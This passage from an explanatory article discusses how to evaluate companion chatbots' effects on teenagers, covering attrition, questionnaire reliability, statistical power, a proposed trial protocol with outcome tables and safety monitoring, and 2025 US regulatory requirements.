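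The study also lost 63% of its participants, which creates further doubt. Most had left the recruitment website, but people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they measured, but this adjustment can't correct for a crisis or recovery that happened after the first survey.

All three studies recruited only adults, whose average ages were about 40, 34 and 30. In the studies of minors described earlier, Kim's adolescents only read conversations, and Maheux's data included no measure of wellbeing. So none of this evidence shows how using a companion chatbot for months changes a teenager's wellbeing.

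### What an unreliable measure costs

Random error in a questionnaire doesn't create a false effect on average, but it makes a real one look smaller:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

If a chatbot truly worsens teenagers' mood by 0.30 standard deviations, and the questionnaire used to measure mood has a reliability of .5, the observed effect will be about 0.30 × √.5 = 0.21 standard deviations.

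The evaluator then needs a much larger trial. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of participants is

number in each group = 15.7 ÷ (observed effect)²

The trial would need about 175 teenagers in each group if the measure were perfect, and about 350 if its reliability were .5. At that lower reliability, a trial with only 100 in each group would detect the harm about a third of the time. When it missed the harm, a company could truthfully announce that its trial had found no significant harm.

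By the same formula, a simple comparison in the Replika trial, with about 91 people in each group, had an 80% chance of detecting an observed effect of about 0.41. Accounting for people's starting scores would improve on that, but the trial could still easily have missed a small effect, so its null result rules out little.

Measuring more often is usually cheaper than recruiting more families. If the errors on different occasions are unrelated, the average of four measurements, each with a reliability of .5, has a reliability of .8. The observed effect would then be about 0.27, and the trial would need about 220 teenagers in each group instead of 350. But averaging can't fix the disclosure problem, because a parent whose daughter has stopped confiding in him will be wrong in the same direction all four times.

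### A protocol for a trial with teenagers

An evaluator could test a companion chatbot without giving it to teenagers who have never used one, by recruiting existing users and randomly assigning them to two versions of the same app, for example versions only one of which tells users it will always be there. If the versions look alike, neither the families nor the interviewers need to know who has which. This would estimate the effect of that design choice, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

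To estimate the effect of having a chatbot, the evaluator could recruit families who have decided to allow one and randomly assign some to start now and others to start in two months. These families would know their group, so their expectations could affect their answers on every questionnaire. In either design, the evaluator should ask each informant at the start what effect they expect. In the first design, the evaluator should also ask each informant at the end which version they think the teenager had.

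Before collecting any data, the evaluator should choose one primary source for each outcome, as in this example.

| Outcome | Primary source | Second source | Independent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood and loneliness | Teenager | Parent, reporting signs | Interview with a clinician who doesn't know the group |
| Withdrawal from family life | Parent, counting events | Teenager | Blind rating of a filmed family conversation |
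| Sleep | Wearable tracker | Teenager | Late arrivals in school records |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Teenager | Coded log | Logged use after an agreed week without it |

The choice has to come first because people can always find a reason to trust one informant over another afterwards. In four experiments on reports of a child's improvement, *Informant Discrepancies in Judgments About Change During Mental Health Treatments* found that laypeople and clinicians trusted informants they believed had insight into the particular disorder. Two evaluators with different beliefs about fathers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from Nora's case. Choosing afterwards also raises the risk of a false positive. Four outcomes with three sources each give 12 results, and if the chatbot did nothing and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one was significant.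 The evaluator should name one of the four outcomes as the main one.

The headline result comes from the primary source, but the evaluator should publish each informant's result separately, with its margin of error. In the invented example, a combined score would have hidden the change in disclosure, because the average of self-reported and parent-reported distress would have fallen from 15% to 13%.

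The evaluator should start measuring before teenagers get the chatbot or the new version, ideally with two rounds two weeks apart, so that a single bad week doesn't become the baseline. Teenagers could then answer questions every two weeks for at least several months, with a later follow-up. Anyone who stops using the chatbot should stay in the study and in their original group. If the evaluator drops teenagers who quit because the chatbot upset them, it will look safer than it is.

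The independent criterion needs to cover the setting where the harm might occur. A clinician can ask about nights and weekends, while a teacher's rating mainly covers school hours. The clinician shouldn't see the questionnaires or ask about the chatbot until the ratings are complete.

If there is a credible sign of suicidal plans or abuse from a teenager, a parent or a log, a trained person should contact the teenager the same day, even if the other sources look fine, so somebody has to check the answers as they arrive. An independent board that knows which group is which should count these events and have the power to stop the trial. The evaluator should not wait for statistical significance if several teenagers in one group are in danger.

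The evaluator should also write down in advance what conflicting results will mean. The table shows some possible conclusions for low mood.

| Teenagers | Parents | Blind interviews | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Good evidence of benefit |
| Better | No change | No change | Teenagers report feeling better, but the interviews don't confirm it |
| No change | Better | No change | No claim of benefit; check whether parents now know less |
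| No change | Worse | No change | No claim of harm yet; check whether teenagers now tell parents more |
| Worse | No change | Worse | Good evidence of harm that parents haven't noticed |
| No change | No change | Worse | Possible harm; repeat the interviews and check for concealment |

"No change" should mean that the margin of error excludes any difference large enough to matter. A small trial that finds no significant difference usually can't meet that standard, so its result should count as "unknown".

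### What regulators and companies ask for

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harms of companion chatbots to children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI. The orders don't set a standard for what counts as good evidence.

California's companion-chatbot law, as signed in October 2025, is more specific about the product. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal content. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

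The number of referrals is useful for checking that a safeguard is working, but it is a poor measure of wellbeing. It could rise because more users are in danger, because more of those users confide in the chatbot, or because the software has become better at recognising them. Counts of alerts to parents, such as OpenAI's alerts, are just as ambiguous. Neither the orders nor the law requires a company to compare teenagers who use its chatbot with similar teenagers who don't, or to report teenagers' and parents' answers separately.

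The law's three-hour reminder is a minimum, so a company could randomly assign consenting teenagers to a reminder every hour or every three hours without withholding any required protection, then compare their sleep and mood over a school term. Time in the app would be the easiest outcome to measure, but it wouldn't show whether a teenager who closed the app after a reminder went to sleep or opened a different chatbot.
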